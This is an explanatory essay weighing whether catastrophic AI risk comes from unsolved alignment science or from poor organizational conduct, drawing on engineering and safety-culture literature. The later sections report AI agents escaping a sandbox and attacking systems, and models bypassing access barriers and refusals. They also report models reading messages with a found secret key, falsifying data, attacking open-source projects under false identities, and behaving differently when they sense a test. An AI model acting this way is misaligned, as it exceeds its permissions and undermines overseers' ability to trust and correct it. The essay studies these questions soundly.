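# Whether catastrophic AI risk comes from unsolved science or from operational failure

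## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Some AI researchers and executives think that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe. In the worst case, people would lose control of these systems and have no clear way to regain it. Those who take this possibility seriously disagree about its source. One camp points to missing science, because nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system reliably pursue what its makers intend, or how to check that it does. The other points to conduct, meaning how carefully companies build, test and secure their systems, and whether they stop when they see warning signs. The answer affects where money, staff and political pressure should go.

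Would it be safe for the best-run organization imaginable to train a highly capable AI today? Someone who attributes catastrophic risk to unsolved science says no, because good management cannot supply knowledge that nobody has. Someone who attributes it to operational failure may reply that such an organization would have recognized that it could not tell whether the training was safe, and would have held off. Both expect trouble if the training goes ahead without that knowledge, but they disagree about whether the decision to go ahead is the core of the problem or a side issue.

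Events in 2026 made the question concrete. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described the best-known case in an essay quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing a swarm of AI agents (models that pursue a goal with software tools and little supervision) in a supposedly isolated environment. The agents got out and attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto suggested that such hacks show either that the technology is uncontrollable or that the whole industry is negligent. He called the choice between these explanations irrelevant to his own point, which was that safety problems had become real. The choice still matters a good deal for deciding what to fix.

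### What a frontier developer does

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, divides this work into stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of text, images and other data. They then pretrain the model, which is a network of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. During pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

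Post-training prepares the model for use. Engineers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want and also use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer. For conversation, the scores come from human preferences. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications.

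Engineers then build the model into a larger system, with filters, web access and software that lets it plan and carry out long tasks. The company may deploy that system internally, for its staff, or externally, for customers and the public. Outsiders know especially little about internal use, but a model can do damage there before anyone decides to release it, for instance while writing code with access to the company's computers. For external release, the company can offer access through an interface it controls or publish the weights, which nobody can then recall. After deployment, the company monitors and updates the system. At every stage, somebody makes a go/no-go decision about whether to begin, continue, release or stop. Some developers made such a decision when they paused training in 2026.

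### Alignment and verification

Programmers write ordinary software as instructions that other people can read. An AI model's behaviour comes from weights set during training, which nobody can read in the same way. Alignment means making a model pursue what its developers intend, including in situations they did not foresee.

Most of the difficulty lies in that last condition. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever tendency led to a good score, and more than one tendency can do so. Suppose developers reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. A model that has learned to write correct programs will score well, but so will one that has learned to make the tests pass by any available means. On most exercises the two will behave identically. They will behave differently on a task where cheating is easier than writing a correct program, which the developers may never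 have thought to include.

Verification means establishing by test, inspection or proof that a system is aligned, rather than assuming it from good behaviour. Engineers in other fields use the word more narrowly. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) separate verification ("did we build the system right") from validation ("did we build the right system?"). They add that neither check generally captures how a complex system will behave in real use. In the dispute over AI, the word has to cover both questions, because no developer has a complete written specification of its intentions to check a model against.

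### Safety culture and high-reliability organizations

Much of the second camp's vocabulary comes from older hazardous industries. Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats danger when rules and managers are absent. The phrase dates from a review of the 1986 Chernobyl accident. *Safety Culture* (1991), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safety advisers, formally defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, that make it an overriding priority for nuclear plant safety issues to "receive the attention warranted by their significance". A 2016 version, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), replaces the reference to nuclear plants with the broader "protection and safety".

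The advisers divided safety culture into the framework that management sets up and the way staff respond to it. They expected organizations to object that they already did all this, so they attached a long list of questions for self-examination. They also held that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically, and that staff have to carry out their duties with alertness, sound judgement and "full knowledge".

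To give a hazard the attention it warrants, people need some idea of how serious it is, and nuclear engineers in 1991 could draw on reactor physics for that. But the IAEA report, outside its formal definition of safety culture, also lists an inherently questioning attitude among the attributes of such a culture, and people can take that attitude toward what nobody knows. The two camps in the AI dispute disagree in large part about whether a safety culture can still be effective where the underlying science is missing.

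A high-reliability organization is one that runs a hazardous system for long periods with very few serious accidents. The idea grew out of studies of flight decks on aircraft carriers, of electrical power generation and transmission, and of an air traffic control centre. Weick and Sutcliffe (2015), in *Managing the Unexpected*, describe the puzzle common to all of them as "a million accidents waiting to happen that didn't". The two management scholars distilled five principles from this research. Weick and Sutcliffe, in *Managing the Unexpected*, a short article for managers under the same title as the book, explain them along these lines:

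- Preoccupation with failure: people report errors and treat each lapse as a possible sign of weakness elsewhere, especially after a run of success.
- Reluctance to simplify: they look for evidence against their first explanation and resist filing a strange event under a familiar heading.
- Sensitivity to operations: they keep a close and constantly updated watch on what is happening from minute to minute.
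- Commitment to resilience: they build up spare skills and capacity, so that they can contain an error and recover from it quickly.
- Deference to expertise: in trouble, the lead passes to whoever knows most about the problem at hand, whatever that person's rank.

The preface to the 2015 book adds that, according to newer analyses, the original organizations were all the best of their class. Because researchers drew the principles from these organizations, it is unclear how much of the organizations' record the principles explain and how much comes from something else, such as long practice with a familiar machine.

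### The two views in their strongest forms

The unsolved-science view is that catastrophic AI risk comes mainly from nobody knowing how to align or verify advanced systems. Its defenders can grant that careless companies make matters worse, but they argue that careful execution requires a sound procedure, and nobody has one for advanced AI. Suppose the ideal organization from the opening question trains a model by the best current methods, makes no mistakes, and sees the model pass every available test. It still cannot tell which of several tendencies the training has produced. A preoccupation with failure helps if failures show up while they are small. But if a very capable system behaves well until nobody can correct it, the first informative failure may come too late to learn from.

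The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this view some support. Using evidence from before December 2025, it reports that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, that tests before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, and that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. These findings establish a gap in knowledge, but not how much of the catastrophic risk comes from it.

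The operational view is that the risk depends mainly on how carefully developers execute, test, decide and stop. Its strong version, unlike the easily refuted claim that discipline can simply replace knowledge, starts from the observation that ignorance alone harms nobody. A catastrophe requires someone to train the system, connect it to other computers and keep it running without knowing what it will do. Organizations make those choices, and they can choose differently even if the science doesn't advance. Amodei (2026) makes a related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". Developers would still need to be careful if the science did advance, because a programming error can make a sound alignment technique fail.

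Defenders of the operational view can also appeal to history. Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew beforehand about the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but that social, political and economic pressures kept anyone from acting on them. If AI follows that pattern, somebody will know about the relevant hazard in advance, and the outcome will depend on whether anyone acts on the warning. Kroll and colleagues reject the framing of risk from hypothetical future AI, so others would have to defend extending their historical claim to an AI catastrophe.

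The operational view also involves more than following rules. The US health-research agency AHRQ describes high-reliability organizations as ones that expect new threats to keep emerging and no two accidents to be exactly alike. A company run this way would treat its own ignorance about a model as a hazard to manage. Defenders of the unsolved-science view would ask what the company could do about that hazard other than not train the model.

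### Three meanings of "stems from"

A person who says that catastrophic risk "stems from" unsolved science could mean several different things. Kroll and colleagues note that accidents arise from a combination of contributing factors and may have no single root cause. When a disaster needed several things to go wrong together, it stems from each of them in one sense and from none of them alone in another. At least three claims hide in the phrase:

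- The necessity claim: a catastrophe could not happen if people knew how to align and verify advanced systems.
- The share claim: ignorance of how to do so accounts for most of the probability of catastrophe.
- The priority claim: the next unit of effort, whether a dollar or a year of someone's work, does more good in alignment research than in organizational discipline.

A hypothetical hospital shows how the necessity claim can be true while the priority claim is false. Each year, 100 of its patients die of an infection for which no drug exists. Ten of them arrive already infected, and the other 90 catch it from staff who don't wash their hands. A drug would have saved all 100, so the necessity claim is true of every death. If the hospital spent a spare million dollars on drug research, it would raise the chance of a working drug this year from zero to 1%, saving one life on average. Spending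 the same money on basins, gowns and supervision would prevent 40 deaths, so the priority claim is false.

The hospital example also shows why the share claim is ambiguous. A drug would prevent 100% of the deaths and perfect hygiene would prevent 90%. These figures add up to 190% because 90 of the deaths needed both the missing drug and the unwashed hands. Ignorance and carelessness therefore each account for most of the deaths. Estimates of the probability of a single AI catastrophe can overlap in the same way, so two people could each show that their favoured cause accounts for "most" of the risk without contradicting each other.

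The million dollars would instead be better spent in the laboratory if the staff already washed their hands perfectly, or if the infection travelled through the air past any gown. The case for the laboratory is also stronger over thirty years than over one, because a drug keeps saving lives. For AI, the priority claim similarly depends on facts that the necessity claim doesn't settle: how soon research could produce results compared with when dangerous systems arrive, how much developers could still improve their conduct, and whether better conduct reduces this hazard at all.

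The priority claim is about how to divide effort between science and operations, so a person can also want more of both. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) called for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention could keep up. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, Amodei wants companies to put more resources into operational excellence as well as into alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing.

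Unlike the hospital, which cannot turn its patients away, an AI developer can decline to train a model, and this difference affects those proportions. Someone who counts declining as part of discipline will think discipline can do far more to prevent a catastrophe than someone who takes the word to mean only careful execution. The two may disagree about the priority claim for this reason alone.

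## The argument that discipline cannot replace missing knowledge

The unsolved-science view rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can specify what an advanced autonomous AI system should do, or check that it will do it.
2. The first situation in which such a system could cause irreversible harm will differ from every test that people can run safely.
3. Organizational discipline executes and checks known procedures. It does not supply procedures that nobody has.
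4. So discipline alone does not prevent catastrophe.

The best-known proponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He argues that people don't know how to align a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), not that alignment is impossible. He thinks they could probably build an aligned one in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple methods that turn out to work. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, similarly limit their prediction of human extinction to a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding.

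In 2021 someone asked Yudkowsky whether his pessimism came mainly from technical or social difficulties. He said technical, and added that even if a handful of AI projects cooperated perfectly, they could not stop somebody else from building a lethal system a few months or years later. A participant objected that this sounded like a failure of humanity to coordinate. Yudkowsky replied that the problem was technical given any level of coordination he found remotely plausible. So his answer depends partly on a political forecast. Someone who thought a worldwide halt was achievable could accept everything he says about the technology and still call the main obstacle social.

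### What engineers do when a device has to work

Steven Byrnes's *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026) gives the most detailed comparison with ordinary engineering. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can match capable people at most kinds of mental work. Byrnes now researches alignment, but from 2015 to 2021 he was a physicist at an engineering firm where his colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and a sensor package that had to operate inside the sun's outer atmosphere. He worked on early-stage designs and says he has no real expertise in high-reliability engineering, but he saw a good deal of how his colleagues practiced it.

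By his account, the team first works out exactly what the device should do in every situation that matters, and what temperatures, vibrations, loads and adversaries it will meet. The engineers then build models that connect the tolerances of single components to the performance of the whole. These models include the chance that each part will fail and what happens if it does, so they usually show where the design needs redundancy, safety margins or regular inspection. The team then runs simulations and laboratory tests. A good test produces many measurements rather than a simple pass, because a measurement that differs from the prediction reveals something the model left out. Even then, nobody really counts on the device until realistic full-scale tests have also matched the predictions.

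The rest of Byrnes's list is closer to what most people would call discipline. Engineers assemble the device under onerous box-checking systems and test it at each stage, from components to finished product. They verify and validate the software. Staff care about getting things right when nobody is watching. The organization analyses faults and near misses, has people attack its designs, and often holds suppliers to the same standards. Most of this work means checking something against a specification or a model, so the team must already have done the first half of the list.

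### Specifying and checking an autonomous system

Engineers at Byrnes's old firm could state in a sentence what a sensor had to do. It had to output a measurement of one quantity at fixed intervals, with noise and drift below fixed limits, as long as conditions stayed within a stated range. A bridge designer can specify just as briefly that the bridge must not fall down, or sway more than a certain amount under a certain load and wind.

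Suppose an AGI's owner tells it to make $250 billion the way Jeff Bezos did, by founding and running an innovative company. Nobody could have given Bezos a specification in 1994 that covered cloud computing, because he and his employees invented that business years later. The AGI could create that much value precisely because nobody knew in advance what it should do. On any given day, it would be working on a task that nobody can now imagine, in a world that may have changed radically. It would judge success by intuitions that a person would need years to acquire, and it would make decisions too fast and in too many places for people to keep track of them.

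Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, thinks engineers should specify and check AI anyway, and Byrnes wrote partly to answer him. In 2021 Achiam said that if AI developers adopted the safety practices common in other engineering professions, "we'll get there". He called the wholesale rejection of those practices one of the dumbest mistakes a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he asked for hundreds of pages of documentation setting out specific behaviours and error tolerances for each area of application. OpenAI later put him in charge of its mission alignment team. It has since disbanded that team and made him "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

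*Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* (Mowshowitz, 2024) includes a fuller version of Achiam's position, from 2023. He expected the market to give AI systems increasingly complex decisions with little human oversight, so he wanted safety work to proceed domain by domain. For example, developers would work out how to get a model to make financial decisions without risking massive losses, and how to limit the resources it can allocate to its own computing and retraining. In each domain, they would build datasets, model the process, and turn safety constraints into training objectives.

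This programme makes sense where people already know the domain. A bank can write down how much money a trading system may commit and test whether it stays below that limit. AI companies already do a good deal of this work. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that much of the safety work on current chat models consists of writing a giant specification for how the model should respond when someone asks for a bioweapon or medical advice, or asks whether it is conscious. But the commenter broadly agrees with Byrnes about AGI, because an AI that founds companies will enter domains for which nobody has written a specification yet. Achiam's other estimates help explain his confidence. He thought a very sudden takeoff in AI capability extremely unlikely, and he once put the chance of everyone being dead within ten years at about one in a million.

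Byrnes argues that developers cannot make an AI safe just by listing what it must not do, such as break the law. If the AI obeys the letter of the list, a smart system trying to get things done will find loopholes however long the list is. If it obeys the spirit, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would be enough, but nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably does this. This argument works better against long lists of rules for the AI's conduct than against limits on the equipment around it. For example, another commenter suggests an isolated switch that cuts the power to a data centre. Engineers can specify and test such a switch much as they would a bridge, but they would still have to know when to use it, and it would not stop a copy running somewhere else.

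Some researchers are trying to supply the knowledge that is missing according to the first premise. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of methods with three components: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the outside world, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that connects the two and provides a quantitative guarantee. Success would refute the premise. For the company-founding AI, though, the first component would have to describe how the AI's decisions affect markets, rivals and technologies that don't exist yet, which is the same difficulty Byrnes raises.

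The premise sets a higher standard than people usually apply to each other, since nobody had a specification for the human Bezos either. Investors and customers could rely on long experience of what people are like, and on courts that could restrain him. They would need some other reason to trust a new kind of mind. Byrnes concludes that a useful specification would presumably cover the AI's motivation or disposition rather than its individual actions, but he admits that he doesn't know what that would look like. Until somebody does, Achiam's reply refutes the premise for AI systems whose tasks people can describe in advance, but not for those with open-ended tasks.

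### The first dangerous situation

The sensor package in Byrnes's example flew on the Parker Solar Probe. Engineers could expose it to heat and radiation on the ground, but they couldn't try it in the sun's corona. It had to work there the first time, and it did. Byrnes thinks AGI developers will also have only one chance to get it right. They can test their systems in safe settings, but at some point the systems will be spreading around the world on their own, inventing new technologies, with a real opportunity to entrench their power permanently.

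This difficulty is called distribution shift, a systematic difference between the conditions in which people test a system and those in which they use it. The probe's engineers succeeded because they understood the device well enough to predict how it would behave in conditions they could not reproduce. The probe is therefore evidence that careful people can succeed at the first attempt if they have this kind of understanding. Some frontier developers accept that AI presents this difficulty. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, treats severe risks as needing a radically different approach from most others because developers cannot wait to observe them in the real world. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that models can fail to apply the values they learned in training as situations become less like that training,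 according to The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay*.

Byrnes argues that gradual progress doesn't help if the danger lies at the end of it. Many people expect it to help because, if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can find and fix its faults before moving on, and no single step takes them far from what they have tested. Byrnes compares this to physicists who worry that a nuclear bomb of a certain yield might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb with a tenth of that yield first, and then one with a fifth, would make them little safer. He therefore considers the speed of AI progress irrelevant. However slowly it comes, he argues, a world with millions of very fast AGIs that learn continuously and coordinate with each other will differ from any sandbox.

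The analogy assumes that a small test shows only that the atmosphere did not ignite. But physicists who measured how heat spread from the small explosion, and had a theory to compare it with, could learn something about the large one. The analogy's relevance to AI therefore depends on whether weaker systems show measurable early forms of the failures that would make stronger ones catastrophic.

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, argues that people can learn about alignment before a failure would be fatal. Christiano wrote it partly in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, meaning the first time that failure would be fatal, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier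 experiments and failures. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates these two claims. Christiano notes that researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, as well as standards for understanding a model's inner workings that they could not yet meet. He also sees nothing in foreseeable methods that would require a "drastic" jump from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training a system as its abilities grow.

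Yudkowsky had argued that many of the worst problems won't appear naturally while systems are still weak. A system might behave well to deceive its developers, but it would have reason to do so only once it was capable enough to benefit. Christiano responds that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. He argues that if they can't solve it, they will fail no matter what else they know, and if they can, they can go on to study the other problems. That seems a fair answer to the claim that testing is useless, but it doesn't show that a deception problem solved in the laboratory will stay solved. Gradual training also doesn't remove Yudkowsky's other concern, that some system will be the first with a real option of overpowering its operators, and nobody will have watched an earlier one face that choice for real.

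Once the two claims are separated, the second premise supports a different conclusion from Yudkowsky's. Christiano thinks the need to succeed on the critical try makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one. In most fields, developers whose product doesn't work have to find out why. An AI company can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so it isn't forced to finish the research before going further. On this account, the science is missing partly because developers can proceed without it, and a more disciplined organization might finish the research first even though the market doesn't require it.

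The other hope is that AI systems will do much of the research. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, put this to Yudkowsky in 2021. He agreed that people would have great difficulty aligning arbitrarily capable systems, but expected AIs to be doing most of the research at some point, perhaps before any of them were inclined to take over. Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to solve alignment would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, abilities he considered among the most dangerous to use. Christiano, whose view is closer to Ngo's, expects AI to become very useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He also observes that in almost every field it is much easier to check a solution than to find one. But people would still need to recognize a sound alignment method when an AI proposed it, and if they could not, the first premise would apply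 here too.

Both hopes also depend on having enough time. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, predicts that AI will improve continuously, with no distinct "AGI moment", and that safety researchers will become much more productive. But it also predicts no buffer between the arrival of expert AI scientists and the wide use of autonomous AI in high-stakes settings. If so, developers would be learning from systems that the world already relied on.

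Christiano sounded more alarmed in September 2026, when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Anjaly Raj, 2026) reports his warning that fully automated AI research could produce more algorithmic progress in six months than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. If it takes three months to find a failure, understand it and test a repair, ten years of progress at the old pace would leave time for 40 such rounds, while the same progress in six months would leave time for two. Automated researchers might also shorten each round, but people would have to trust them with more of the checking. Christiano still thinks OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly, which suggests he thinks conduct still matters.

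Developers can therefore learn from safe tests by iterating, and this probably narrows the gap they have to cross. But the premise requires only that some gap remain at the first dangerous step, and Christiano grants that one will.

### Reliable parts and robust systems

If nobody can engineer a whole AGI to high reliability, perhaps people can engineer smaller pieces and build up from there. One commenter on Byrnes's essay proposes starting with narrow targets, such as ensuring that a single run of a language model has a 99.99% success rate at certain kinds of hacks. The commenter compares this to vehicle engineering, which doesn't solve every problem vehicles bring but can still be a big part of the solution.

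Byrnes compares this to a plan for safe cars that covers only a dry, warm, indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. A car that is 99.99% reliable there may be 10% or 0% reliable at high speed in cold rain. He calls a system reliable if it consistently does a specific thing in a specific situation, and robust if it keeps working when the situation changes. He is willing to believe that language models can become extremely reliable, but says that they sometimes behave erratically in strange situations and that, after years of work, nobody has built one that users cannot "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring its restrictions. The objection does not depend on the complexity of traffic, because it applies to a single car as much as to a billion.

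Another commenter argues that developers would be aligning a whole data centre of AIs rather than one chief executive, so they could use the methods by which engineers build dependable systems from undependable parts. Suppose that each AI makes a harmful choice once in a thousand decisions, and that three AIs vote on each decision. If they err independently, two or more will be wrong only about three times in a million. But three copies of one model have the same weights, so a strange situation that misleads one will probably mislead the others. In the worst case, the rate goes back to one in a thousand. Even that rate would have been measured in familiar conditions, and nobody knows what it would be in unfamiliar ones.

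Keeping the most capable systems out of unfamiliar conditions looks more promising. Another reader of Byrnes's essay suggests confining them to bounded work, such as proving theorems or writing software inside a sealed environment, where engineers using ordinary high-reliability methods have something definite to check. Even if the seal would not hold forever, it might hold long enough for alignment research to advance. Confinement would avoid much of the distribution shift, so developers would have less need to predict behaviour across it. It would also mean giving up AI that runs companies on its own for years, for which Byrnes sees a "quadrillion-dollar" incentive, so the approach depends on developers' conduct.

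The third premise also understates what discipline can do. Careful organizations produce knowledge: Byrnes's engineers design tests to reveal what their models have left out, and they study near misses. They learn most when they can compare a result with a quantitative prediction. If a sensor should drift by two units and drifts by five, the engineers know they have misunderstood something and roughly how badly. An AI developer who sees a model behave oddly in a test often has no comparable prediction, and so cannot tell whether the oddity is trivial. Discipline ensures that someone notices and investigates, which improves the chance of finding the missing theory but doesn't guarantee that anyone will find it in time.

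Mowshowitz takes a similar position on Achiam's proposal. He considers ordinary safety practices necessary and better than what AI companies were doing, but doubts that they will be enough, "other than perhaps via 'realize you need to stop'". That exception reveals a gap in the argument, whose premises show that an organization cannot make a dangerous AGI safe by building it carefully, but leave open the possibility that a careful organization will decline to build one.

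Yudkowsky answers that somebody else will build the AGI instead. He thinks that restraint by the leading companies would only delay the outcome unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He may be right, but this is an additional premise, about competition and politics rather than science. The argument needs it to show that one well-run company cannot keep everyone safe. Otherwise, the argument shows only that building AGI carefully is not enough, and a company could still exercise discipline by refusing to build it.

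### Yudkowsky's own demands on organizations

Yudkowsky does not treat discipline as optional. An AI researcher once asked him what a good AGI project would look like, and he wrote down his answer in November 2017. MIRI published it as Yudkowsky (2022), *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. For each of six requirements he described several levels of performance, from token efforts upward:

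| Requirement | Token performance | Adequate performance |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | People who oppose the very idea of aligning AGI do not hold power over the project. | The whole command structure, board included, understands the danger. The board accepts that technical leaders may prepare to erase the AI rather than let it become public. |
| Research closure | Researchers can keep a discovery secret at moderate personal cost. | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and information goes only to those who need it. |
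| Operational security | Random people cannot wander through the building. | Major governments cannot steal the code unnoticed without a special effort. |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders do not openly favour a dictatorship run by themselves. | Leaders and staff have an explicit long-term commitment to human values, and put not destroying humanity first. |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that an AI won't automatically do what they want. | A technical lead who has devised deep new alignment measures has almost unlimited authority, and everyone expects the work to be terribly hard. |
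| Resources | The project has enough money, talent and computing power to attract more. | The project can get things done two years ahead of anyone else. |

These standards follow from Yudkowsky's forecast that, for at least a year, the AGI would not yet be safe enough for the one task that would stop other projects from destroying the world. During that period, anyone with the code could remove its safeguards, run it at full power and cause the catastrophe. A single leak would be fatal, and a project without a long lead would not have time to wait. On this forecast, operational failure could destroy the world even while the best alignment researchers were making progress. Someone who expects many companies to advance together, with no such period, has less reason to want this degree of secrecy.

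MIRI's strategy from the same year called for both operational discipline and scientific understanding. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI colleague, quoted it in the discussion under Yudkowsky's document. MIRI expected that if anyone ever built an aligned AGI, it would be because an operationally adequate project had a technological lead and a strong understanding of how its system worked. The developers would have to be able to state and check every basic assumption behind their claim that the system was aligned. Byrnes also thinks both are needed. Even if the science existed, he argues, companies would still have to apply it rigorously, and he doubts that they have the skill, culture or time to do so, or that most of them even want to.

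Alignment mindset belongs partly to each side of the dispute. An organization can cultivate one part of it, the expectation that the work will be hard. But it also includes the ability to invent new alignment measures, and Yudkowsky knew of no clear instructions by which a project could acquire that ability. People with ordinary caution may not recognize deeper caution when they see it, so they may not realize they lack it. He called this difficulty "the real killer", and thought that a new project would in practice have to trust him or Soares, with Christiano as a partial exception, though outsiders have no obvious way to check that judgment.

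MIRI's own record suggests that the right mindset is not enough. By Yudkowsky's standards, MIRI had more of the alignment mindset than almost anyone. Yet Bensinger wrote under the published document in 2022 that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed, and that they knew of no new direction promising enough to become their own focus. MIRI was small and had nothing like the resources on the list, so the test is imperfect.

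## What can be verified about advanced models in late 2026

The unsolved-science argument assumes that nobody can specify what an advanced AI should do or check that it will do it. Tests of the models available in late 2026 show how far this is already true. They bear on three questions: whether developers can get the behaviour they want in tests, whether they can tell if it will continue outside tests, and whether they understand why it occurs. A driving examiner can see a learner stop at every red light without finding out whether the learner would stop on an empty road at night, or why the learner stops.

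### Behaviour in tests

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one group of tests, the models used email, web browsers, sales software and other workplace applications. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, so a careless model could easily leak data or buy something without authorization, but every task had a safe solution. Sol produced a misaligned outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%.

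In those runs the models worked without the "confirmation policy", a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user for approval. Ordinary users get the policy by default. With it, the rates were 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra, so users see a smaller improvement than in the first pair of figures. The policy is an operational safeguard that needs no advance in alignment science, and it removed more than half of Sol's misaligned outcomes. Better training had a larger effect, since Astra without the policy had a lower rate than Sol with it.

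The other comparisons mostly point the same way:

| What OpenAI counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Trying to get around a second model's refusal to allow an action | 5% | 0% |
| Attacking a planted, off-limits target during a very hard hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work for OpenAI staff | 0.135% | 0.063% |

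OpenAI built the first two of these tests after Astra finished training, so Astra cannot have learned their exercises. It built the hacking test after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Astra's training penalized cheating on other tasks, but OpenAI says it did not create training exercises to match this test. These precautions make it more likely that Astra learned something general about respecting limits, although 19% is still a high rate of ignoring them.

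The coding simulation covered 54,218 tasks and produced 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. At Astra's rate, a million such tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read workplace messages without asking permission. OpenAI found no case in which Astra's action was part of a broader misaligned plan.

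Anthropic publishes an overall judgement of its models' risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties, and also reports that the company had rated its more capable Claude Fable 5 as posing "very low" alignment risk. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the company's rating for Opus 5 as very low too, but higher than for models it released before Claude Mythos Preview. Risk depends on a model's capabilities as well as its alignment, so a model could pose little risk because it is well aligned or because it is too weak to do much damage unnoticed. The risk could therefore rise from one model to the next even if alignment did not get worse.

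Developers can get much of the behaviour they want under test conditions, and have recently become better at it. Anyone who says that nobody knows how to align a model at all must be using a stricter standard of alignment than this.

### Behaviour outside tests

Good test results are weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure this ability, called evaluation awareness, by looking for signs of it in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. Such signs appeared in 9.6% of Astra's runs in the coding simulation and 2.8% of Sol's. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model showed them, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but OpenAI could only exclude tasks on which a model wrote down its suspicion.

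Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the instructions explained the harm that false labels would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. That result implies, with 95% confidence, that the true rate under those conditions is below about 0.015%. The calculation assumes that future runs resemble the tested ones, which is in doubt. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour did not provide substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

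The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked open-source software projects unrelated to the exercise, for example by contributing malicious code under a false identity. OpenAI's hacking test had not revealed this behaviour. The attacks occurred in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

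A clearer instruction cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%. This supports the operational view, because writing one doesn't require solving alignment. But somebody has to foresee which instruction a situation needs, and on open-ended tasks people often can't.

AISI could not tell how much Astra's suspicion that the exercise was a simulation affected its behaviour. If Astra attacked only when it correctly judged the targets to be fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real situations. However, AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope. A model that suspects it is being tested may therefore behave well because it expects to be graded, or badly because it thinks nothing is real, and either can make test results misleading. AISI also looked for sabotage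 of AI safety research and found none, but it cautioned that it had tested only a small range of behaviours in simulated settings.

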